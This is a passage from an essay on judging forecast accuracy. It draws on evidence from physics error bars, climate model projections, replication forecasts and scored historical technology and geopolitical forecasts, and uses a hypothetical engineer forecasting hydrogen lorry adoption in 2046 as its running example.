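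A rule that works for one quantity may not work for another. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. An International Energy Agency scenario that assumed rapid growth in renewables had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond gave no error estimate for their figure, and warned that production seems more likely than cost to drift from an exponential trend. Their backtest was of costs, so it lends this forecast little support.

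The most serious problem is choosing a rule after seeing the data. Suppose an analyst tests twenty useless rules on past data, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking impressive by luck. The chance that at least one will look impressive is 64%. If she publishes only that one, her backtest will be accurate but, like a lucky guesser's perfect record, will give no evidence that she can forecast. This kind of selection can also happen without any intent to deceive, because people are more likely to hear about trends that have lasted, such as Moore's law, than about trends that stopped.

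Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the errors in their data, so part of the good fit is built in. The problem is mild because they adjusted only one number to fit thousands of forecasts across twenty horizons, and there was no guarantee that a single value would fit them all. A stricter test would fix the rule first and then apply it to technologies that its designers hadn't looked at. The strictest test would be to publish the forecasts and wait for the outcomes, which would take as long as testing a person's forecasts.

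The hydrogen engineer can use a trend for the parts of her forecast that have long records, perhaps the cost of fuel cells or electricity. She still has to judge how those costs will affect lorry buyers' choices in 2046, and what governments will allow them to buy. A backtest of the cost rule doesn't measure how well she makes those judgments.

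## Whether fields with controlled experiments forecast better

Experiments have taught engineers a great deal about fuel cells, but none directly covers the hydrogen engineer's forecast about lorries on European roads in 2046. This weakens any argument that her forecast is more trustworthy than a political analyst's because her field tests its ideas by experiment.

### Controlled methods

In a controlled empirical method, researchers compare cases that differ in only one factor and describe what they did well enough for others to repeat it. To test whether a new membrane makes fuel cells last longer, an engineer could run pairs of cells that differ only in their membranes, at the same temperature, pressure and load. If the cells with the new membrane keep outlasting the others, and other laboratories get the same result, she has good reason to think the membrane is the cause.

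Medical researchers can't hold everything about their patients fixed, so they assign treatments at random, which makes the groups similar on average. But a field can forecast extremely well without experimenting on the thing it forecasts. Astronomers can't experiment on the planets, yet they predict eclipses centuries ahead, because planets move very regularly and almost nothing disturbs them.

### From an experiment to a forecast

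Suppose the new membrane doubles the life of a fuel cell in the laboratory. That result helps with a forecast only if it also holds on the road, where cars have to start in freezing weather and take in dirty air. Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty unquantified*, uses the term "usefulness problem" for the question of how people can use measurements made under one set of conditions in another. AI scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it, raise the same problem.

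The engineer also needs to know the starting conditions, such as what fuel cells cost today and how many filling stations exist. Even then, her forecast can fail if people's later choices outweigh the effect she measured. For example, a government could ban diesel, or battery makers could cut their prices so far that nobody wants hydrogen.

Say she is 95% sure that the membrane will last on the road. She thinks hydrogen lorries have a 40% chance of dominating sales in 2046 if the membrane lasts and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is about 38%. If further experiments made her certain that the membrane would last, the forecast would rise only to 40%. Nearly all of her uncertainty is about things she can't test in a laboratory.

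### Physicists' error bars

Physicists publish measurements with error bars, which show how far each measurement is likely to be from the true value. An error bar is in effect a forecast of what later, more precise measurements will find. Such forecasts ought to be easy for a field with controlled experiments, because a constant such as the speed of light does not change over time or in response to government policy.

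Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined past measurements of these constants and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. They used a surprise index, the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. The index would be 2% if the error bars were right and errors followed a bell curve. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, put the physicists' index at about 10% to 40%. According to a more detailed breakdown of the 1986 results on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside their 98% ranges, and in seven smaller sets the share ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

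Physicists still did better than most people. When psychologists ask people for ranges that are 98% likely to contain a checkable quantity, 20% to 45% of the true values typically fall outside them, according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter.

The speed of light is the best-known example. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) describes Henrion and Fischhoff's chart of measurements from 1875 to 1958, in which the values shifted by far more than their error bars. Measurements between 1935 and 1941 agreed on a value about 17 kilometres per second below the modern one, and some physicists suggested that the speed of light was changing. That value was off by less than 0.006%, but physicists were too confident in it.

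Controlled conditions can contribute to this overconfidence. Youden observes in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that physicists often estimated their errors from repeated readings under carefully controlled conditions. When two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by many times either laboratory's estimated error. When a physicist takes every reading with the same instrument, the instrument's faults stay constant and never show up as disagreement between readings.

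If each of n readings has a random error with standard deviation σ, and all of them share a bias b, then:

error bar = σ/√n

expected squared error = σ²/n + b²

With σ = 10 and b = 3, four readings give an error bar of 5 and a typical error of 5.8. A hundred readings give an error bar of 1 and a typical error of 3.2. The extra readings improve the estimate but make the error bar much more misleading.

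Some biases are very hard to anticipate. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) gives the example of the Large Electron–Positron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. For its first five years, nobody considered that local trains might affect measurements of the mass of a particle called the Z boson. Physicists eventually traced odd variations in the accelerator's magnetic field to electric current leaking from the railway line into the vacuum pipe.

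Bailey examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For each quantity, he divided the difference between every pair of measurements by the pair's combined standard deviation. The table shows how often pairs disagreed by more than two or five of these standard deviations.

| Type of measurement | More than two | More than five |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical trials | 18% | 2.0% |
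| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Medical researchers' error bars were about as reliable as physicists', even though patients vary much more than particles do. But uncertainty in nuclear and particle physics typically halves every 15 years, whereas a new medical study is usually less precise than the best earlier one. So the physicists' methods gave them more precise results, but didn't make them better at estimating how wrong those results might be.

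Selective publication can't fully explain the large disagreements, because they were most common in the comparisons between laboratories, where each laboratory measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or the others' results. Elsewhere, expectations may have hidden some disagreement. Physics measurements published around the same time agreed more than those published far apart, which suggests that recent results influenced physicists or that they shared methods.

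Reliability also varied within institutions. When Bailey looked separately at six experienced national laboratories, large disagreements were fairly rare in comparisons of physical standards such as mass and length, but much more common in chemical measurements, such as mercury in salmon. Even though both kinds of work are controlled, a laboratory's good record on one task is limited evidence about the reliability of its error bars on another.

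Later measurements have sometimes been consistent with the error bars on physical constants. *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Taylor and Cohen, 1990) reported that new results had cut the uncertainties in the 1986 values by a factor of five to seven but had changed the values by less than two of the 1986 standard deviations. This is encouraging, but it covers only four years, and scientists calculate these constants jointly, so they don't count as separate successes.

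### Past climate projections

Physicists can measure in a laboratory how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs, but nobody can run a controlled experiment on the whole Earth. Climate scientists use models to apply the physics to the planet, and they have to make assumptions about future emissions.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the temperatures recorded afterwards. They checked each projection over 16 to 40 years, so all were long-range forecasts. Using only later temperatures made the test stricter than a backtest, because scientists may have adjusted their models to fit temperatures they already knew.

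Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming, meaning that the 95% range for the difference between the two included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can fail because the model misrepresents the climate or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. McKitrick (2020) makes the same division, and points out that the emission forecasts come from social and economic projections outside the climate model. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues looked at how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate. They expressed this as the warming implied by a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre:

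implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

For example, suppose forcing rises by 1.5 watts per square metre and the temperature rises by 0.6°C, which implies 1.48°C of warming for a doubling of CO2. A modeller who expected 2 watts and 0.8°C would be wrong about the temperature but would pass the corrected test, because her figures also imply 1.48°C.

After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting no change. A score of 0.69 means the error was roughly 31% as large as that of a no-change forecast.

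| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| UN climate panel, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average didn't change because the correction helped some projections and hurt others. The climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues thought their middle scenario was perhaps the most plausible, but it overestimated later warming by about 54%. It assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. If warming is proportional to forcing, correcting for this (1.54 divided by 1.27) leaves an overestimate of about 21%, so most of the error came from the assumed emissions rather than the climate model.

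The two 1970 projections did well on temperature partly because their errors cancelled out. They left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made the models too sensitive, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. Judging the models by their temperature forecasts alone would therefore overrate them.

Which score to use depends on the decision. Someone planning sea defences in 1988 needed to know how warm the world would become, so the uncorrected 0.48 is the right score for the forecast they would have used. The corrected score is the right one for deciding whether to trust the physics in a new climate model.

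The results are impressive but amount to far fewer than 17 independent tests. All the projections are for the same planet over overlapping decades, and three are different scenarios from Hansen's 1988 paper, at most one of which could come true. Beating a forecast of no change was more impressive for the earliest projections, because in the early 1970s scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. By the 1990s, the fair baseline was a forecast that recent warming would continue.

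### Scientists predicting experiments

Researchers can also forecast the results of experiments in their own field. Most of the difficulties of forecasting 2046 don't apply there, because the experimenters control the conditions and get the results fairly soon.

Cancer researchers still forecast poorly in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017), which tested them on the first six studies from a large replication project. The studies were preclinical, meaning they came before any trials on patients. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat of the experiment would again produce a statistically significant result, and a 50% chance that it would find an effect of the same size. Five of the six repeats had reported results, and none of those five succeeded on either measure.

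Someone who gave each of the five a 75% chance of a significant result would get a Brier score of 0.56, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. According to *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*, the drug companies Bayer and Amgen had already tried to reproduce dozens of findings in cancer research and related areas, with success rates of 11% in one effort and 25% in the other. A forecaster who used the higher rate for every study would have scored 0.06. Researchers had some reason to discount these rates, because the companies hadn't said which findings they tested or how, but a forecast of 75% was still hard to justify.

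Five results are too few to measure how overconfident cancer researchers are in general. If the repeats were independent and each had a 25% chance of success, all five would fail 24% of the time. But if each had a 75% chance, all five would fail about once in a thousand times.

Researchers with a higher h-index did better in this study, unlike in the clinical trial forecasts that Atanasov and Himmelstein described. But those with more expertise in the topic did worse. Specialists may be more attached to the findings they work with, or may know many reasons why an effect should be real without knowing how often such effects disappear.

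This is partly a failure of the field's own controls. Cancer biologists run controlled experiments, but a controlled method also requires that others can repeat them, and here the repeats failed. When the project's final results appeared, Rodgers and Collings (2021) concluded in *What have we learned?* that preclinical cancer research was less reproducible than it should be. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compared such research to a machine for choosing which ideas to test on patients, and judged that it was putting forward many findings that don't hold up. These results give readers reason to doubt the field's findings as well as its forecasts.

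Researchers have been better at forecasting the results of behavioural experiments. In a 2018 study by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, academic experts predicted how hard people would work at a simple task under 15 different incentives. The experts' average forecast came close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. As a group, the experts were more accurate than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives from best to worst. Their accuracy was unrelated to their academic rank or citation counts.

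*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science* compares how well researchers and 223 people recruited at the University of Auckland forecast the effects in another behavioural study. The researchers' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.61 with the results, against 0.38 for the recruits' forecasts. The researchers' median squared error was 0.09, and the recruits' was 0.28 (these were forecasts of effect sizes, so they aren't Brier scores). Expertise clearly helped, but averaging the first forecasts of about half the recruits gave an error of 0.13, which made up much of the difference.

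Replication markets, in which researchers trade on whether a repeat of a study will succeed, have also had some success. Anna Dreber and colleagues tested them on 41 psychology studies and found that the market price predicted the right outcome 29 times. However, 25 of the repeats failed, so predicting failure every time would have been right only four fewer times.

Better feedback might improve these forecasts. *Politicizing mask-wearing*, a paper on predicting the success of attempts to change behaviour, leaves the effect of feedback and training on forecasters to future research. All of these forecasts also concern experiments whose conditions the researchers had already fixed, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how people will behave in twenty years.

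### Energy demand and social change

Shlyakhter (1994) fitted curves to past errors to compare experts' overconfidence in physical measurements with their overconfidence in projections of population and the American energy sector. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter, the curves imply that the true value is more than two reported standard deviations from the estimate about 25% of the time for physical and environmental measurements, and almost 50% of the time for population and energy projections. If the errors were normally distributed and the reported standard deviations were accurate, this would happen about 5% of the time.

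The energy data included nearly 400 projections of American demand in 1990 that the government published in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Forecasters had more information by 1987, and their projections were generally closer to the truth, but they also gave narrower ranges, so about the same proportion of outcomes fell outside them.

This is the clearest evidence so far that experts are less overconfident in fields with controlled experiments. But it compares measurements of mostly fixed quantities with forecasts of quantities that people can change. The energy forecasters also never said how likely the truth was to fall within their ranges, so Shlyakhter and his colleagues assumed 68%. If the forecasters meant the ranges only as rough scenarios, they were less overconfident than these figures suggest.

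Igor Grossmann and colleagues tested social scientists more directly in a 2023 study. They gave teams of researchers past data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and asked for monthly forecasts for the following year. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as a historical average, or than the combined forecasts of members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject and used simpler models.

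Psychologists and other social scientists run many controlled experiments. But an experiment might show that reading a particular message makes people less hostile to the opposing political party, without showing how many people will read such messages next year or what else will make them angry. The tournaments began in 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting almost everything the teams had to forecast, so the teams may also have done worse than they would in a normal year.

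### Comparing the fields

The table adds two cases from earlier sections, rain forecasts and short-range political questions, to compare fields with and without controlled methods and fast feedback.

| What people forecast | Controlled method | Fast feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain the next day | For the underlying physics | Yes | Well calibrated |
| Behavioural experiments | Yes | Partly | Researchers did fairly well |
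| Values of physical constants | Yes | No | Excellent estimates, but error bars too narrow |
| Replications of cancer studies | Yes | No | Average forecast of 75%, but none of five succeeded |
| Global temperature, 16 to 40 years ahead | For the underlying physics | No | Much better than forecasting no change |
| Short-range political questions | No | Yes | The best forecasters kept beating most others |
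| Social change over a year | Partly | Partly | No better than simple models |
| Energy demand, three to seven years ahead | No | No | Ranges far too narrow |

The cancer forecasts show that researchers in a field with controlled experiments aren't necessarily good forecasters. The Good Judgment Project shows that people can forecast well on subjects where controlled experiments are almost impossible. Fast feedback looks more closely tied to success, but forecasters can get it only on questions with short horizons, which are also easier. We can't tell from the table whether the fast feedback or the easier questions explain the success.

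Comparing fields also can't show how much controlled methods help, because the fields differ in how predictable their subjects are, how far ahead people forecast and how researchers scored the forecasts. A correlation of 0.61 for behavioural experiments and a skill score of 0.69 for climate projections look similar, but they measure different things. The comparison isn't a controlled one either, since nobody can randomly assign fields to use experiments or not.

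Comparisons within a field hold more of these differences fixed. In Hansen's middle scenario, the same scientists forecast both the climate's response and the growth in forcing, in the same year and over the same period. They forecast the response, which depended on tested physics, much better than the growth in forcing, which depended on what people would do. This is only one scenario, but the 1990 projection by the UN climate panel shows the same pattern. It overestimated the growth in forcing by 55%, and correcting this raised its skill score from 0.63 to 0.86.

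### Trusting the forecast or only the findings

A field's experiments give readers good grounds to trust a forecast when the outcome depends mainly on something researchers have tested in similar conditions, when researchers know the starting point, and when later human choices can't change the outcome much. A forecast of how many hours a fuel cell will run in a lorry could meet this standard, but a forecast that most new lorries will run on hydrogen in 2046 doesn't, because that depends heavily on prices, laws and rival technologies. An engineer's experiments are still a reason to believe what she says about the fuel cells themselves.

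The reader could ask her to split her forecast in two, as the climate scientists did. She would first say how well hydrogen lorries would sell if fuel prices and regulations followed a particular path, and then how likely that path is. Her experiments support parts of the first answer, such as how much fuel a lorry would use, but hardly any of the second. If she has no scored forecasts of markets or policy, the reader has no more reason to trust her second answer than any other well-informed person's.

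Someone using an expert's forecast should allow for how often later results have fallen outside the ranges given in that expert's field, as Shlyakhter recommends. If 14% have fallen outside the field's 98% ranges, as in the typical set of physical measurements that Henrion and Fischhoff examined, they should treat a new 98% range as an 86% one. For a twenty-year market forecast, they should probably widen the range further, since energy forecasters looking only three to seven years ahead were more overconfident than the physicists.

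## What past long-range forecasts show

The most direct way to find out whether people can forecast technology decades ahead is to check the forecasts they made decades ago. Several researchers have done this and found hit rates (the share of forecasts judged successful) ranging from 14% to 76%. Much of this gap comes from how the researchers chose and scored the forecasts, so a reader can't use either figure as the chance that a new twenty-year forecast will come true.

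### Collections of old forecasts

In 1967, the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities rate each one. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the scale, which ran from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 ("Okay") or better, and about 45 of the hundred met that standard. The experts gave some of their best ratings to satellite broadcasts to people's homes and pervasive business use of computers. They gave some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

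Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied forecasts that each named a year for some event. According to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, a forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of that year. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, that meant between 1997 and 2003. About 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those with longer horizons did, even though the rule allowed them larger errors, such as six years either way for a twenty-year forecast. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts more than twenty years ahead as outliers, so the 14% figure mostly covers horizons shorter than the hydrogen engineer's.

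Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much higher figure for military technology. They used five sources from the 1990s that looked ahead to about 2020, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a war novel. From these they extracted 81 statements, such as that armies would use robotic ground vehicles as scouts. Ten senior civilian Army scientists acted as judges, and four to ten of them rated each statement. A statement counted as entirely true if such a system had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, anywhere in the world. Judges could also give partial credit. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving more weight to those who knew most about the subject. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

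Some long-range forecasts come from panels that use the Delphi method. An organiser sends experts a questionnaire, which they answer separately and usually anonymously. The organiser then shows them a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and asks them to reconsider. After a few rounds the answers tend to settle. The method is meant to pool what experts know without letting the most senior or most talkative person dominate.

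Japan's government has run large national Delphi technology surveys about every five years since the early 1970s. Comparing successive surveys can reveal likely errors long before the forecasts come due. If each new panel thinks a technology is as many years away as the last panel did, the earlier dates were probably too optimistic.

Kott and Perconti also report a small Delphi study by Parente and Anderson-Parente. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine wouldn't. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had turned out right. This is weak evidence of skill. Someone who tossed a coin for each prediction would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time. And if all five errors were developments that the forecasters expected but that never happened, someone who predicted that none of the 18 would happen would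 have got 14 right.

A Delphi panel can also agree on a mistake, because experts who move towards the group's answer may only be copying each other's errors. The researchers Gene Rowe and George Wright, whom Kott and Perconti cite, suggest that accuracy may not be the right test of a Delphi exercise, because the consensus it produces may be more valuable. That could be true for an industry that needs to agree on a plan, but someone deciding whether to invest in hydrogen needs the consensus to be right.

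### Why the hit rates aren't comparable

| Collection | Years ahead | What counted as success | Hit rate or average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 1 to 10 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 | Yes-or-no prediction was right | 72% |
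| Kott and Perconti | About 20 to 30 | A working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

A forecast can succeed under one of these rules and fail under another. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a new kind of missile would exist in 2020. If engineers had it working by 2008, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the missile arrived before the window from 2013 to 2027. If the missile arrived in 2026, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a failure and Fye and colleagues would count it as a success.

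The forecasts also differ in what they cover. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, define technology forecasting broadly enough to include an invention's timing, its performance and how fast it spreads. Kott and Perconti required only that a system work, because whether armies buy it depends on politics and wars. That standard is reasonable for a research laboratory choosing what to study, but it would count a forecast that hydrogen lorries would be available as correct even if only one manufacturer offered them and nobody bought any. The engineer's forecast is about most new lorries sold in Europe, which is much harder to get right.

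Forecasts of how fast technologies spread have had some apparent success. Kott and Perconti describe the TechCast project, whose forecasters predict when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. For forecasts made ten years ahead, its validation studies put the typical error between one year early and three years late. However, a date error can be calculated only for a technology that has arrived, so a forecaster whose successes are all within three years could also have predicted many technologies that never appeared.

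Choosing forecasts after the fact can raise a hit rate too. Kott and Perconti picked their 81 statements when they already knew roughly how things had turned out, and left out any that were too vague to judge. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". This may have made some cautious writers look overconfident and given others credit for forecasts they had barely committed to.

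The list also includes forecasts that contradict each other. One source predicted that lasers on combat aircraft would be able to destroy other aircraft, and another that laser weapons wouldn't be available on ground or air platforms. Two other statements, about electromagnetic guns, also contradict each other. At most one statement in each pair could be entirely true. These four are among nine statements about weapons fired at visible targets, the category with the lowest average score (0.50). That score partly reflects disagreement between the sources, so it is a poor measure of how accurate any one of them was.

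Kott and Perconti also counted a statement as correct if it pointed to an area where researchers had made significant progress and were still investing, and 89% of the statements met this standard. Because both men helped run a laboratory that makes such investments, the measure partly reflects whether the Army agreed with the forecasters about what was worth studying.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge a more serious gap. They didn't count important technologies that nobody in their sources predicted. Even if every forecast were accurate, an army relying on them could still lose a war to a weapon they omitted.

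### Computing and everything else

Computing forecasts did much better than others in two separate collections. Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar difference between statements about sensors, communications, cyber warfare and command systems, which had an average score of 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour, which averaged 0.65.

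Albright's result alone could have been luck. The hundred forecasts covered nine fields, with about eleven forecasts in each. If every forecast had the same 45% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one of nine fields of that size had nine or more hits would be about one in eight. The similar result for military technology, from different forecasters in a different decade, makes luck less likely. Kott and Perconti report that the difference they found was statistically significant, but their test treats the 81 statements as independent. Many came from the same authors and depended on the same advances in electronics, so the evidence is weaker than the test implies.

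Albright attributes this to computing's clear trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, which forecasters could extend. He recommends looking for such trends, especially where falling costs let more people experiment and make further improvements. His advice fits the success of simple extrapolation for technologies with long records of falling costs. But forecasters in 1967 couldn't know which trends would last.

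*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions made by Americans in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions of the technological changes themselves, which gives some reason to doubt forecasts about a technology's place in society. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific subject.

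If Wise's result applies today, the hydrogen engineer's knowledge of fuel cells may not help her forecast lorry sales any better than other people. But Wise compared whoever happened to publish predictions. Specialists may have made bolder or more detailed predictions, which would make them look less accurate even if they knew more.

### What the old records leave out

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser concluded that past exercises can teach very little about how accurate long-range forecasts are. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, needed to know how far to rely on its own long-range forecasts. Most arguments Muehlhauser had seen, on either side, rested on a few striking examples. Journalists praised the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 as highly accurate, for example, but Kott and Perconti know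 of nobody who has scored them.

To get better evidence, Muehlhauser commissioned a new study from Fye and colleagues. Carie Mullins registered the team's plan in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to adjust their methods to get a result they like, and published the study in 2018. The team collected old long-range forecasts and looked for data to check them against. Muehlhauser also found this study's results difficult to learn from, largely because of problems with the forecasts.

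Many forecasts were too vague to judge reliably. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use sometime between 1971 and 1991. Depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people, this could have come true in any of several decades. Vague wording also affects the hit rates in other collections, because judges have to decide what the forecaster meant. Albright's eight experts differed greatly in how many of the hundred innovations they thought had happened.

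Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the actual number, but they gave substantially different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. To score a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, the team had to estimate the actual number for that year because the sources gave figures for other years.

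Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so readers can't tell whether a hit rate of 45% is good. Kahn and Wiener wrote that responsible people could be found who thought each of their 100 innovations very likely, and that they themselves "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to come true. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 less likely possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought each innovation on the main list was at least 83% likely.

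If Kahn and Wiener had given all hundred innovations an 83% chance, and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.39. At 90% it would be 0.45. Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser's reading is reasonable, but Kahn and Wiener also said that the book didn't try to predict any particular aspect of the future. If they had put a probability beside each innovation, readers wouldn't have to infer how confident they were.

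A baseline is usually missing too. Nobody asked a group of ordinary educated people in 1967 how likely they thought each innovation was, so it's impossible to tell how much Kahn and Wiener knew that others didn't. Mullins and Fye and colleagues compared the forecasts they studied with models of random guessing, but Muehlhauser didn't find these models convincing. Kott and Perconti don't estimate how likely their 81 technologies looked in the 1990s, when some may already have been well into development.

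Past forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range exercises later checked the results. Forecasters rarely competed on the same questions, so their records can't show who was better. In modern tournaments, people know in advance that organisers will score them. Old hit rates may therefore underestimate what careful forecasters can do.

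Finally, nobody randomly assigned forecasters to different methods. Of the nine forecast features Fye and colleagues tested, only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on opinion. But people tend to use quantitative methods when they have plenty of data on something that changes steadily, which is easier to forecast by any method. The same problem affects the drop from 38% to 14%, because people make different kinds of forecasts about the distant future.

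The old collections therefore can't settle whether long-range forecasting is possible. Muehlhauser said in 2019 that he hadn't found any study that scored a large and varied set of long-range forecasts without these problems. The ideal study would test several methods on many new forecasts, but its first results would take at least ten years.

### Accuracy at longer horizons

Researchers can separate the effect of time from the difficulty of the question by tracking forecasts on the same question as its date approaches. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasts improved a great deal between a question's first and last weeks, so accuracy clearly falls with longer horizons when the question stays the same. The effect of horizon is less clear when people choose different questions for different horizons.

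Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, examined forecasts that Open Philanthropy's staff made about their own grants, such as whether a charity would hire enough people by a certain date. The 743 forecasts that staff had scored had an average Brier score of 0.217. About half of all the organisation's predictions had horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of four years or more. Prieto found no clear relationship between horizon and accuracy.

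Prieto suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. He notes that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens in the Good Judgment Project and, to a lesser extent, on Metaculus, but rises on PredictionBook, a website where people record their own predictions. The staff also usually scored their own forecasts, and another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring. These results don't show that long-range forecasting is as easy as short-range forecasting, though they do show that people can make it look easy by choosing their questions.

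In Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, those who forecast best over short periods also tended to forecast best over longer ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the correlations as 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination (telling events that happen from those that don't). If both measures follow a bell curve, an expert who beat 84% of her colleagues on short-term calibration would be expected to beat about 70% of them at the longer horizon. For discrimination, the figure is about 67%.

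This is encouraging, but Muehlhauser learned from Tetlock that most "long-term" questions in that study looked only three to five years ahead, compared with one or two years for short-term questions. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by the time Tetlock published. The correlations would extend to twenty-year forecasts only if skill carried over across a much larger gap between time horizons than the one he measured.

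The correlations could also overstate or understate lasting skill. Tetlock asked each expert for short-term and long-term forecasts about the same countries. An expert who correctly expected a country's economy to collapse within two years would probably also have done well on its economy over five, so one good or lucky judgement could improve both scores. But luck on a limited number of questions makes people's scores less consistent, which would hide some of the lasting skill.

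Muehlhauser found that accuracy in the 2005 study moved towards chance, but by less than he had expected. His expectation came from hearing the common claim that the study shows experts do no better than chance beyond five years.

### Forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years

Tetlock had also asked some experts for much longer forecasts, and these are the best direct evidence on whether skill lasts. In 1988, 13 people gave the probability that each of 21 countries or other groups would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question about a similar list of 21, as well as 40 questions about whether countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. They gave separate probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

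The samples were small, especially for specialists. The 1988 forecasters included four specialists in nuclear weapons, and the 1997 forecasters included eleven, plus nine specialists in borders and secession. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and Tetlock and colleagues had promised them anonymity.

The forecasters could only answer in steps of ten percentage points, and were told to round probabilities closer to 0% than to 10% down to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The rounding hardly changes the Brier scores, since a forecaster who says 0% when the true chance is 4% loses only 0.0016 on average. But it hides differences that could matter a lot, such as whether someone thought the chance was 4% or one in a million.

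The table compares specialists with the other forecasters, who were also well educated. The baseline forecast for every country is the share of events that happened at that horizon. Nobody could have known this share in advance, so the baseline is harder to beat than one a forecaster could have used.

| Question and horizon | Share that happened | Baseline's Brier score | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
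| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
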